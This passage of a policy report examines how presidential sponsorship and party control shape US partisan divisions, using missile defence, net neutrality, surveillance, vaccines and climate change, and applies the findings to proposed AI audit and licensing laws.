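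Most Republicans voted for larger budgets and most Democrats for smaller ones, but members crossed party lines more often than they do today. In August 1986 the Senate rejected a deeper cut by 50 votes to 49. Democrats held 47 seats, so at least two Republicans voted for the cut. In September 1987, when Democrats had the majority, a vote on another cut tied 50–50, and Vice President George Bush broke the tie in the programme's favour. Republicans held 46 seats, so at least four Democrats voted with the administration.

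Ideology explains much of this division. Many Democrats thought that a missile shield would wreck arms control and that the technology would not work, and in the same years they fought Reagan over the MX, a new nuclear missile. They would probably have resisted a large missile defence programme from any Republican president. Donors explain less of the division, because the companies that built the equipment wanted the contracts whichever party was in power, and they had plants in states that elected Democrats. Howell Heflin, an Alabama Democrat, supported the programme, which brought work to Huntsville. Such interests would tend to pull the parties together.

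The best evidence that the president's own position mattered comes from the Clinton years. Clinton's Pentagon dropped the programme's name in 1993 and moved money towards defences against shorter-range missiles. Republicans took Congress in 1994 and pressed for a system to protect the whole country. Clinton vetoed a defence bill in December 1995 partly because it required one. In 1998 Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, proposed a bill to make it national policy to deploy a defence against limited missile attack as soon as the technology allowed. He needed 60 votes to open debate and in May got 59, from all 55 Republicans and four Democrats.

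That July, a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld warned that hostile states could build long-range missiles sooner than American intelligence expected. On 31 August, North Korea fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan. Nine days later, Cochran tried again and got 59 votes, the same number as before.

In January 1999 the Clinton administration set aside money for a possible deployment of missile defenses. In March senators added two amendments to Cochran's new bill. One made the system subject to yearly funding decisions, and the other endorsed further arms reductions with Russia. The administration dropped its veto threat, and the Senate then passed the bill 97 to 3, with the same central policy that 41 Democrats had blocked six months earlier. Clinton signed it as the National Missile Defense Act.

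Other factors may explain part of the change. Senators had only nine days to absorb the North Korean launch before the September vote, and the amendments gave Democrats something they wanted. The 1998 votes were also about whether to start debate, and members tend to follow their leaders more closely on those votes than on a final bill. Still, the Rumsfeld report and the launch had not won Cochran a sixtieth vote by September, and Democrats' opposition collapsed only after their own president stopped objecting.

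The 1999 agreement only partly lasted. When George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty and rushed to deploy interceptors, many Democrats objected again and tried to trim the budget. But Barack Obama and Biden both kept the interceptors. Trump's larger scheme, Golden Dome, received about $25 billion in the 2025 budget law, which passed without any Democratic votes. That law was mostly about taxes and social spending, so the vote is little evidence of what Democrats think of missile defence.

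### Net neutrality before Obama's statement

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. On 10 November 2014, President Obama urged the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that oversees telecommunications, to regulate providers much as it regulated telephone companies. Republican senator Ted Cruz called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet" the same day. The parties in Congress had split over the issue years earlier, however, so this is not a clear case of a president turning a technical rule into a party fight.

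In June 2006, when George W. Bush was president, the House voted on adding a net neutrality rule to a telecommunications bill. Republicans opposed the rule 211 to 11, and Democrats supported it 140 to 58. Alliances were more mixed outside Congress, where the conservative Christian Coalition campaigned for net neutrality alongside the liberal group MoveOn.

Obama promised to support net neutrality as a candidate in 2007, and in 2010 an FCC with a Democratic majority adopted rules by 3 votes to 2. In November 2011 Senate Republicans tried to overturn those rules and lost, 46 to 52, with no senator crossing party lines. Obama's better-known statement came later, so it could not have divided the Senate further. The 2006 vote is a better starting point for judging his influence, because no president was yet promoting the policy.

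The table shows the party difference on these votes and on the two missile defence votes. The percentages are shares of the members who voted.

| Vote | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence: opening debate, Senate, September 1998 | 100% | 9% | 91 |
| Missile defence: passing the bill, Senate, March 1999 | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| Net neutrality: adding a rule, House, June 2006 | 5% | 71% | 66 |
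| Net neutrality: keeping the FCC's rules, Senate, November 2011 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Net neutrality: restoring stronger rules, House, April 2019 | 1% | 100% | 99 |

The gap between the parties grew by 33 points between the two House votes, and a shift among Democrats accounted for 29 of those points. Republicans could hardly have become more opposed than they were in 2006. If Obama's sponsorship had an effect in Congress, it was mainly to unite his own party, although some Democrats who doubted net neutrality also lost their seats in 2010. Trump's FCC repealed the rules in 2017, which gave Democrats another reason to unite.

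Republicans also kept negotiating over net neutrality after Obama embraced it. In January 2015, Republicans John Thune in the Senate and Fred Upton in the House offered a draft bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. It would also have stopped the FCC from regulating internet providers as it does telephone companies. If they had mainly been reacting against Obama's name, they would have had little reason to offer him most of the rules he wanted. Their dispute with him was over how much power to give a federal agency, which the parties had long disagreed about.

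Company interests are harder to separate from party in the net neutrality votes than in missile defence. Large internet providers opposed strict rules and gave money to both parties, which may help explain why 58 House Democrats voted against the net neutrality rule in 2006. No Democrats voted with the providers in 2019, which suggests that the providers' money did not decide the matter. But Google, Netflix and other web companies had backed net neutrality, and employees of such companies gave mostly to Democrats. Democrats may have followed these donors rather than the providers, or they may have followed their own party.

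Voters never divided over net neutrality the way their legislators did. In a University of Delaware poll shortly before Obama's statement, 85% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats opposed letting internet providers charge websites extra for faster delivery. In December 2017, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed people after briefing them on arguments from both sides, and 75% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats opposed repealing the rules. The questions differed, so the two polls give only a rough indication of how much the partisan gap grew, and neither tested a proposal identified as Obama's.

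Five months later the Senate voted to reverse the repeal, with support from only 3 of the 50 Republicans who voted. The other 47 could oppose it despite their voters' views, probably because few people choose a senator based on internet regulation. Polls showing that Republicans and Democrats both want AI audits could be a similarly poor guide to votes in Congress.

### Why most laws still pass with both parties' votes

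Most new laws do not pass on party-line votes, even though presidents divide Congress so reliably. James Curry and Lee made this case in *The Limits of Party* (2020) and extended the data to 2024 in *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026). Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law had the support of 78% of the House and 77 senators, and the averages have changed little. For laws that the political scientist David Mayhew judged important, the figures were 70% of the House and 77 senators.

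Curry and Lee also looked at the measures that majority parties wanted most. They read the opening speeches of House Speakers and Senate majority leaders since 1985 and noted the bills to which leaders gave low, symbolic numbers such as H.R. 1. That gave them 312 priorities, of which 152 became law in some form. In only 14% of the successful cases did the majority push its proposal through against strong opposition without significant concessions. In 54% it began with a partisan proposal and then dropped contested parts to win votes. In 33% it sought broad support from the start, and in 8% it traded, adding things the minority wanted. (Some laws took more than one route, so the figures add up to more than 100%.)

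This is consistent with Lee's earlier finding, because a bill that loses too many votes never becomes law. Of the 312 priorities, 160 failed, so any count of how bipartisan laws are leaves them out. Curry and Lee write in the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government* that legislation generally passes with large majorities from both parties "or not at all". Other votes are often much more partisan. Roll Call's *Vote Studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that when the parties opposed each other on a vote in 2025, House Republicans voted with their party 95% of the time and House Democrats 93%. These votes include amendments, procedural motions and House bills that the Senate never takes up.

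Curry and Lee also studied the priorities of congressional leaders, which overlap with a president's but are not the same. The Miller Center's essay is more pessimistic about presidents, noting that recent ones usually could not get cross-party support on the issues most closely tied to their campaign promises and then turned to executive action, which courts often blocked. AI safety would become one of those issues if a president made it his signature cause.

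A law can also count as bipartisan with little support from the other party. The Miller Center's essay reports that 90% of important laws since 2012 won votes from at least 10% of the minority party's members, but only 64% won votes from a majority of them. In the new Senate, 10% of the Republicans would be five senators. That would be enough to end debate on an AI safety law that every Democrat supported, but the other 39 Republicans could still vote no and might later try to weaken the law.

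### Which bills escape the effect

Bills that answer an emergency often escape this partisan division. In March 2020 the Senate passed the CARES Act, a large pandemic relief package, by 96 votes to 0. Trump was president, Democrats controlled the House, and an election was eight months away, so Democrats had an electoral reason to deny him a success. But voters would have blamed anyone who held up the money. Curry and Lee use the act as an example of agreement reached after serious initial differences.

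Bills that bring money to many places can also survive a president's sponsorship. Biden made infrastructure one of his main causes, yet 19 Republican senators, most of them from states he had lost, voted for his infrastructure bill in 2021. In 2022, 17 Republican senators voted for subsidies to build semiconductor factories. Senators who voted for either bill could claim credit at home for a new bridge or factory, so Biden did not get all the benefit. This helped less in the House, where only 13 Republicans, about 6% of them, voted for the infrastructure bill.

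A bipartisan group of senators had negotiated the infrastructure bill, which gave Republicans a share in writing it. The same is true of the 2022 law that clarified how Congress counts the votes in presidential elections. Each party could expect to be on the losing side of an election some day, so neither could be sure which of them the new rules would help. Curry and Lee count this law, too, as a success for negotiation. (Legislators may also do better when a president says nothing and few people are watching, a method that a later section examines.)

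A president's sponsorship divides Congress less on foreign policy. The Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan* describes research by William Bendix and Gyung-Ho Jeong, who found that legislators sponsor foreign policy bills according to their own convictions, whichever party holds the White House. Those who favour a tougher military stance usually win. However, final votes are more partisan than bill sponsorship. The fight over Reagan's missile shield also shows that calling a policy national security does not protect it from partisan division.

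AI audits have little in common with the bills that most easily escaped partisan division. Audits bring no factories to a senator's state, and without a disaster, nobody will blame a senator for delaying them. But they would bind future administrations of either party, as the law on counting presidential votes does. Republican senators would have more reason to vote for audits if they had helped write the rules and if the law limited what a hostile president could do with the auditors' findings.

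## How trust in a programme depends on who runs it

A Democrat who wants outside audits of frontier developers might still oppose a bill that lets Donald Trump's appointees choose the auditors. She worries that the appointees might go easy on companies that please the president and make trouble for the others. Her objection is to who would hold power under the bill. This differs from following a party cue, which would mean judging the bill by who recommends it.

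Republicans may oppose AI audits because a Democratic president proposed them or because they distrust the officials in charge. These reasons predict different reactions when a Republican takes over the White House. Republicans who object to who proposed the audits should stay opposed, at least until the new president endorses them. Those who distrust the officials should relax once their own side is in charge, while Democrats should begin to worry. In practice the two reactions are hard to tell apart, because a president who keeps an inherited programme will usually defend it too, which also signals to his party's supporters that they should back it.

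### The citrus-spraying experiment

Testing how much the administration matters requires a policy that stays the same while the administration changes. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, found one in Florida's orange groves, where an incurable bacterial disease called citrus greening has helped to cut production by about 90%. On 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe. Campaign groups sued in March, after Joe Biden had become president, and his EPA defended the approval in court with the same scientific report. Burnitt and colleagues could therefore truthfully attribute the evidence to either administration.

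They recruited 5,566 Democrats in April and May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. Two fifths then read that the EPA "under the administration of President Donald Trump" had provided evidence that the risk was small, and another two fifths read the same text with Biden's name. Both groups also saw a photograph of the president named, the same five statements from the agency's scientists, and the opponents' case, which included the worry that farm use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. The remaining fifth, a control group, read neither the opponents' case nor the EPA's.

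In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted the spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% in the Trump group. Burnitt and colleagues counted people as supporters if they scored below 50 out of 100 when asked how far they agreed that the practice should be outlawed. Both groups read the same account of the agency's scientific work, but the Trump group also trusted the evaluation less, by 0.37 standard deviations on an index that included whether the work was thorough.

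Participants also received a one-dollar bonus and could donate any part of it to the United States Public Interest Research Group, a nonpartisan organisation that had joined the lawsuit against the spraying. The Biden group gave 34.3% of the bonus on average and the Trump group 39.4%. This difference is the least secure of the main results. When Burnitt and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble Democrats nationally, it shrank from 5.1 to 3.7 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance, while the differences in support and trust held up.

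People might see the EPA as unusually partisan, so some participants, chosen at random, read about "the relevant regulatory agency" instead. Because the subject was food and medicine, they would more likely have assumed this meant the Food and Drug Administration. Replacing the name made no detectable difference to any of the main results. It also didn't matter whether the photograph showed the president alone or shaking hands with the head of the EPA.

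Distrust did not stop people wanting orange juice. Starting three days later, 4,000 of the participants who drank it at least sometimes completed a seemingly unrelated survey about grocery shopping, in which they chose between cash and an $8 gift card for orange juice. The card was worth $1.69 on average to the Trump group, $1.61 to the Biden group and $1.64 to the control group, differences small enough to be due to chance. Weak evidence suggested that occasional drinkers reacted more than habitual ones. On these results, a voter who distrusts an AI regulator might keep using the models it has approved while supporting politicians who want to abolish the regulator.

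The experiment doesn't fully separate distrust of the people in charge from party cues. Participants read that the Trump or Biden administration supported the decision, which told them who ran the agency but also served as an endorsement. They also inferred where their own party stood. The Biden group guessed that 52% of Democrats favoured the spraying, and the Trump group guessed 34%. The fall in trust suggests that control of the agency itself mattered, but people who turn against a policy for another reason may then trust the evidence for it less. Biden was also president when participants answered, so they were judging whether to believe a past assessment, not whom to put in charge of the next one.

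All the participants were Democrats, because Prolific could not supply enough Republicans for a study of this size. In October 2025, Burnitt and colleagues registered a smaller follow-up with about 1,050 planned participants, also all Democrats. So the experiment gives no direct evidence that Republicans would rate the same science lower when it came from Biden's EPA.

This would matter little outside an experiment if people rarely connected regulators with presidents. Burnitt and colleagues looked for this connection in Fox News, CNN and MSNBC transcripts from 2009 to 2024, covering the 20 non-defence agencies those channels mentioned most. When a programme mentioned an agency's regulation, it also named a presidential administration 37% of the time, rising to 53% for the EPA. Some of these mentions were probably coincidence, since the channels named an administration in 25% of cases when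 no regulation came up.

Legal independence from the president only partly protected agencies from the association. The figure was 34% for the agencies that Burnitt and colleagues classed as independent and 40% for the rest. But their independent group includes the EPA, whose head the president can dismiss at will. Without the EPA, the group's figure would be roughly 30%. The figure for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was only 16%. An AI agency might resemble the commission while few people have heard of it, and the EPA once its decisions become news.

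### Government surveillance under Bush and Obama

Polls on government surveillance include Republicans and cover a real change of president. In January 2006, weeks after the first reports of a secret surveillance programme under George W. Bush, ABC News and the Washington Post asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was acting acceptably. In June 2013, after leaks about the NSA's work under Barack Obama, a new sample was asked a similar question. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) compares both sets of answers and includes a separate question about email that Pew first asked in 2002.

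| Group | NSA surveillance acceptable, January 2006 (Bush) | NSA surveillance acceptable, June 2013 (Obama) | Allow email monitoring, July 2002 (Bush) | Allow email monitoring, June 2013 (Obama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% | 41% | 53% |
| Independents | 44% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| All adults | 51% | 56% | 45% | 45% |

Republicans went from being 38 points more favourable than Democrats towards NSA surveillance to 12 points less favourable, while overall public opinion hardly changed. A week later, a Pew Research Center (2013) poll with USA Today found a similar partisan gap, with 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approving of the government's collection of phone and internet data.

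Partisan shifts in opinion on surveillance between 2006 and 2013 don't prove that people mind it only when the other party does it, because the polls asked about different programmes. The 2006 question was about listening to terrorism suspects' calls and reading their emails without a court's approval. The 2013 question was about secret court orders to track the call records of millions of Americans. The Week's *Americans only care about spying when the other party does it* cites Juliet Lapidos of the New York Times, who pointed out that the courts now had a role. A Democrat who cares about court approval and a Republican who cares about innocent people's records could each have changed sides regardless of who was president.

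Independents offer a rough check, because the programmes and the question wording changed for them too. They became 9 points more accepting of NSA surveillance, while Democrats became 27 points more accepting and Republicans 23 points less. If the independents show how the new circumstances affected people without strong party ties, those circumstances don't explain most of the movement in either party.

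The email question allows a cleaner comparison because Pew used the same wording both times, and it showed a smaller reversal. Support fell by 8 points among Republicans and by about as much among independents. Fading memories of the September 2001 attacks could explain both declines, but not the 12-point rise among Democrats. The exact sizes of these changes are unreliable because the samples were small, with margins of error in 2013 of about 9 points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats.

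A change of president probably altered how the parties judged surveillance, but by less than the headline figures suggest. It is unclear whether people were responding to trust in the president or to his cues. Bush and Obama each defended the surveillance carried out under him, so a Democrat who came to accept it in 2013 may have trusted Obama not to abuse it or may have taken his word that it was needed.

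### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccination programme also passed from one party to the other. Trump's administration paid for the vaccines' development and authorised the first in December 2020, and Biden's administration ran most of the vaccination campaign from January 2021. Before the November 2020 election, some Democrats openly doubted whether regulators could withstand pressure from Trump to approve a vaccine in time for the vote. In a debate that October, Kamala Harris promised to be first in line if doctors recommended a vaccine, but said that if Trump told people to take it, "I'm not taking it."

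Trust in the president was probably not the main influence on willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19, since Republicans were never keener than Democrats under Trump. In May 2020, Pew found that 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were willing, counting people who leaned towards each party. By September both figures had fallen by 21 points, to 58% and 44%. Fear of Trump's meddling might explain the fall among Democrats, but it can hardly explain an equal fall among Republicans.

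The gap between the parties then grew from 14 points to 27. In February 2021, a month into Biden's presidency, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said they would get a vaccine or already had. But 11 points of the Democrats' 25-point rise had come by late November, when Trump was still president, though Biden had won the election and two vaccines had done very well in trials. Republicans became slightly more willing between November and February. The figures are consistent with the handover having a moderate effect on Democrats, and they give no sign that it drove Republicans away in the first weeks after it.

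In a 2020 experiment, Bokemper, Huber and colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical vaccine and varied its approval date (*Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures*, 2021). People thought the vaccine was less safe and less effective, and were less willing to take it, when it was approved a week before the presidential election rather than a week after. Trump would have been president on both dates, but he had an electoral motive to hurry the approval only before the election. Their distrust was therefore a response to suspected political pressure on the regulator, and not only to who was president.

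An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised both confidence and willingness among supporters of both parties, even when the approval came before the election. Fauci worked for the government that Trump led. At that point, at least, many people could distrust a president and still believe a scientist who served under him. (Fauci later became a divisive figure himself, so the result may not hold for an expert who spends years in the news.)

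### Support for AI development since 2024

Something similar may have begun to happen with AI. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 American adults a day since April 2024, asking how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the answers of 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans' average support was higher than Democrats'.

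Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party holds power in Washington. He offers this only as a hypothesis for further study, because the survey covers a single change of government and other things changed at the same time. AI was becoming more commercial, which may have appealed to Republicans, and more closely associated with Elon Musk, which may have worried Democrats. People could also have adopted their party leaders' view of AI without considering who would control it.

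The data are also limited for this purpose. The survey reaches eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, and each party accounts for only part of them, so the monthly averages are imprecise. The respondents come from Prolific and are not fully representative of Americans. The question is also about developing AI, which private companies mostly do, and not about regulating it. One Republican may welcome faster development because he trusts the administration to step in if something goes wrong, and another because he expects it to leave companies alone. They would give Jones the same answer but disagree about a law on AI audits.

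The November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, allow a partial test because Trump will still be president when the new majorities take their seats in January 2027. Jones plans to keep collecting answers until at least June 2027. If people respond to their party's share of power, the gap between the parties should narrow. If they care mainly about the presidency, it may not close until a Democrat wins the White House. Neither result would settle the question on its own, but the hypothesis would be more believable if the gap began to narrow in January with no other obvious cause.

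### A licensing body under presidential control

Distrust of whoever is in charge would matter most for a policy that gives officials a lot of discretion, such as an AI licensing agency whose permission a frontier developer would need before releasing a new model. Suppose the president appoints the agency's head and can dismiss them at any time. The agency would judge a few named companies one at a time, partly on security evidence it could not publish. Voters would have little to go on except their opinion of the officials. By contrast, anyone who wanted to check the EPA's case for streptomycin could at least read its report.

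Supporters of the opposing party would then have reason to doubt the agency whatever it decided. If it approved a model from a company whose chief executive was friendly with the president, the approval would look like a favour, and a refusal to one of his critics would look like revenge. Judging by the vaccine experiment, a licence granted just before an election would probably reassure fewer people than the same licence granted just after it.

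A change of president could then reverse which party trusted the agency. If opinion followed the pattern of the NSA polls, total support would stay roughly level while Democrats and Republicans switched sides. This would be less damaging than a permanent link to one party, because each party would trust the agency some of the time. But the party out of power would always be suspicious of the agency, and would need to win only one election to get the chance to weaken it.

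Legislators have to consider who will run a programme before they vote for it. A Democratic senator who supports a licensing law in 2027 would be giving licensing power to Trump's appointees until January 2029 and to unknown people after that. A Republican would be comfortable with the first two years but nervous about the rest. If the law took effect only after the next presidential election, neither could be sure whose side would benefit, which might make agreement easier. But companies would go on releasing models without licensing for those two years.

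The traditional answer is to make the agency independent, usually by giving it a commission with members from both parties whom the president cannot easily dismiss. That protection is weaker than it used to be. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Congress and the president both put pressure on agencies, courts are reconsidering how much control a president may have, and some agency leaders question whether their agencies are independent at all. Jamison also rejects the idea that an agency is either independent or not. For example, a licensing body could have a fixed budget and a protected scientific staff but a chair who answers to the president.

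Career staff already limit a president's control more than most voters realise. In *Personnel is Policy*, Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found that agencies often assign even important new rules to career officials whose politics differ from the president's, and that agency leaders tend to choose expertise over loyalty when they can't have both. Rules assigned to these officials take longer to finish, attract more public criticism and are more likely to be challenged in court. An AI licensing body that relied on its experts regardless of their politics might be fairer than its opponents feared, but slower than developers or safety advocates would like.

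Even if career staff ran an AI agency fairly, the public might not trust it, because people would hear more about the president than about the staff. In the citrus experiment, Democrats read statements from the agency's scientists and still trusted the evaluation less when Trump's name was attached. Fauci's endorsement did better, perhaps because people already knew him and could judge him apart from the president. A new AI agency would have nobody like that at first, so people would judge its early decisions by the reputation of whichever president was in office.

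This distrust would matter less for other AI safety measures. If a statute lists the incidents that companies must report and sets the deadline, the officials who receive the reports have few chances to favour particular companies, though they could still ignore or leak a report. Audits fall in between, and how much trust they require depends on who picks the auditors and whether the government can act on the findings. A voter who distrusts the president can therefore consistently support a reporting law and oppose a licensing body.

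## How climate change became a party issue

The experiments described above measured how one or two messages affected people's opinions within minutes or days. Americans have heard politicians repeat themselves about climate change for decades, and for much of that time Democrats did most of the talking. Climate is also a good test of the rival explanation, because energy companies and conservative groups spent years fighting limits on greenhouse gases.

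### One question since 1997

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 when they think the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the share who answered that they already had. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap, in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Main events since the previous row |
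|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Senate sets conditions for a climate treaty, 95 to 0 |
| 2001 | about 60% | about 49% | 11 | Al Gore loses the 2000 presidential election |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 | Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | Recession; Barack Obama's election; House passes a cap-and-trade bill (2009) |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Green New Deal (2019); Donald Trump's two presidencies |

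Democrats rose by 36 points between 1997 and 2026, while Republicans fell by 19, so Democrats account for nearly two thirds of the change. Even if it is entirely true that Democratic politicians drove Republicans away, that explains only part of the gap.

Republicans' views on the cause of warming changed more than Democrats' did. In 2001, 72% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 52% of Republicans attributed warming more to human pollution than to natural changes. By 2026 the figures were 90%, 65% and 28%. The scientific evidence grew stronger over those years and independents became slightly more convinced, so something else must explain the fall among Republicans.

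Opinion on policy is about as divided. In a Pew survey from March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question.

### The Kyoto debate of 1997

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts or seriously harmed the American economy. The resolution was sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The parties were agreeing on what a treaty must not do, so the vote is poor evidence that a bipartisan coalition for cutting emissions ever existed.

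In the autumn of 1997, Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared a national survey of 688 adults taken just before the campaign with another taken just after it. Overall opinion hardly changed, and most people in both surveys thought that warming was real and that something should be done about it. But opinion did become "more politicized", as Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook (1998) put it in *American Opinion on Global Warming*.

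The surveys cannot show that Clinton caused the change, because voters were hearing from both him and his opponents. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming* (Krosnick and Visser, 1998) notes that businesses and other groups were paying for advertisements at the same time.

Politicians began to divide over the environment before voters did. *GOP vs. Dems* (Begley) reports that the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright trace the split to Ronald Reagan's attacks on environmental rules as an economic burden and to the Republicans who took control of Congress after the 1994 election. Voters were still close together on environmental spending in the mid-1990s. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) found that party predicted people's environmental concern steadily better across Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, but that voters seemed to sort themselves by party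 only as they learned where the politicians stood. John Zaller's model of public opinion predicts that voters will follow politicians in this way.

### Gore and the news

Gore had been Clinton's vice president and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about his lectures on warming, made him the country's best-known advocate for climate action. In 2007 he featured in nearly a fifth of newspaper stories on climate change, nearly a quarter of those on network television and more than half of those on Fox News. Around the time of the film's release, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

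Those figures come from *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. It argues that Republican voters turned against climate science largely because Democrats kept telling them to accept it. The supporting research is in Merkley and Stecula (2020), *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used software to search news coverage for messages from each party's politicians and for other possible influences, and compared the results with the scepticism measure over time.

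From the 1990s on, between 90% and 100% of Democratic politicians' messages in the news endorsed climate science or called for action. Republicans' messages were less consistent. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% cast doubt on the science, and the share opposing either the science or climate policy did not exceed 40% until Obama's second term. Republicans also appeared less often. At times more than half of climate stories mentioned a Democratic politician, while the share mentioning a Republican eventually fell below 10%. Republicans who followed the news therefore heard a clear message from Democrats and a less frequent, mixed one from their own party.

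Merkley and Stecula found that Republican scepticism was more closely associated with Democratic politicians' messages than with Republican ones. The Democratic messages also tended to come before rises in scepticism.

### What the timing can show

A simple equation shows how researchers can look for this kind of influence:

S(t) = a + b × S(t−1) + c × D(t−1) + d × R(t−1) + e(t)

S(t) is Republican scepticism in one quarter and S(t−1) is scepticism in the quarter before. D and R are the numbers of messages from Democrats and from Republican sceptics in that earlier quarter, and e is everything else. If c is positive, scepticism tends to be higher than its previous level would predict after a quarter with many Democratic messages. If c is also larger than d once both kinds of message are on the same scale, Democratic messages predict scepticism better than those from Republican sceptics.

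This makes it less likely that the influence ran the other way, with Democrats speaking up because Republicans were growing sceptical. But a third factor could still have caused both. For example, when a climate bill nears a vote, Democrats might give speeches that reach the news, while energy companies pay for radio advertisements and conservative groups hold rallies that mostly go unreported. If Republicans then become more sceptical, the equation's estimate of the speeches' effect will wrongly include the effect of the advertisements and rallies.

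The method also cannot detect steady influence. If think tanks had spread the same amount of doubt in every quarter from 2001 to 2014, their influence would be part of the constant, a, however large it was. The period also has only 56 quarters and a few big surges in coverage, so a handful of them can determine the result.

Merkley and Stecula ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans to get better evidence of cause. Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers. This shows that Democratic messages can make Republicans more sceptical, but not how much of the change since the 1990s those messages caused.

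Democrats seem to have reacted similarly to Trump. *Backlash or reinforcement*, a study of his 2017 inauguration, found signs that his opposition to climate policy strengthened belief in climate change among Democrats and independents and left Republicans' belief largely unchanged. In Gallup's polls, the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about warming averaged 49% from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 69% since. Among independents it rose from 29% to 45%, and among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%.

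### From McCain to cap and trade

The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) describes Obama's and Republican John McCain's positions on climate policy in the 2008 presidential campaign as nearly identical. But the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming had risen from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008, according to Discover's *McCain v. the GOP, Part Umpteen* (2008). In April 2008, when McCain was the presumptive nominee, 49% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center there was evidence of rising temperatures, a wider gap than a year before.

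McCain did not reverse the drift, which fits Stephen Nicholson's finding that McCain's endorsements that year did not win over Republicans. McCain may have slowed the drift, but nobody can know what Republicans would have thought under a sceptical nominee.

Obama then backed a cap-and-trade bill, under which the government would limit total emissions and companies would buy and sell permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, so the share of Democrats in favor was about 78 points higher than the share of Republicans. The Senate never voted on it.

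The share of Americans who thought warming was occurring fell from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009, according to Pew polls reported in Common Dreams' *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009). The recession may have contributed, since belief in climate science tends to weaken in recessions, both in the United States and in other countries. In Gallup's polls, belief that the effects of warming had begun fell by 6 points among Democrats and 12 among Republicans between 2008 and 2010. If the recession affected both parties equally, it accounts for about half the Republican fall. The bill, Obama and organised opposition to both could explain the rest.

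### The Green New Deal

Opinion divided much faster over the Green New Deal, a plan to move the country to clean energy and create jobs. Gustafson and colleagues (2019), a Yale-led team, surveyed 2,018 registered voters in two rounds, in late 2018 and spring 2019. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal* reports their results.

In the first round, 82% of respondents had heard nothing about the plan. After reading a paragraph about it that mentioned renewable electricity, better infrastructure and job training but named no politicians, 81% supported it. MPR News' *Climate wind shift* (2018) warned at the time that most Republicans did not yet know the plan came from the left and might change their minds when they found out.

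In February 2019, Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal as a resolution in Congress. By April, Republican support for it had dropped steeply.

| Group | Support, December 2018 | Support, April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
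| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% | −15 |

In April, 96% of liberal Democrats and 88% of moderate Democrats supported the Green New Deal, within a few points of where their support began. Only 4% of Republicans who had heard "a lot" about the plan still supported it, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*.

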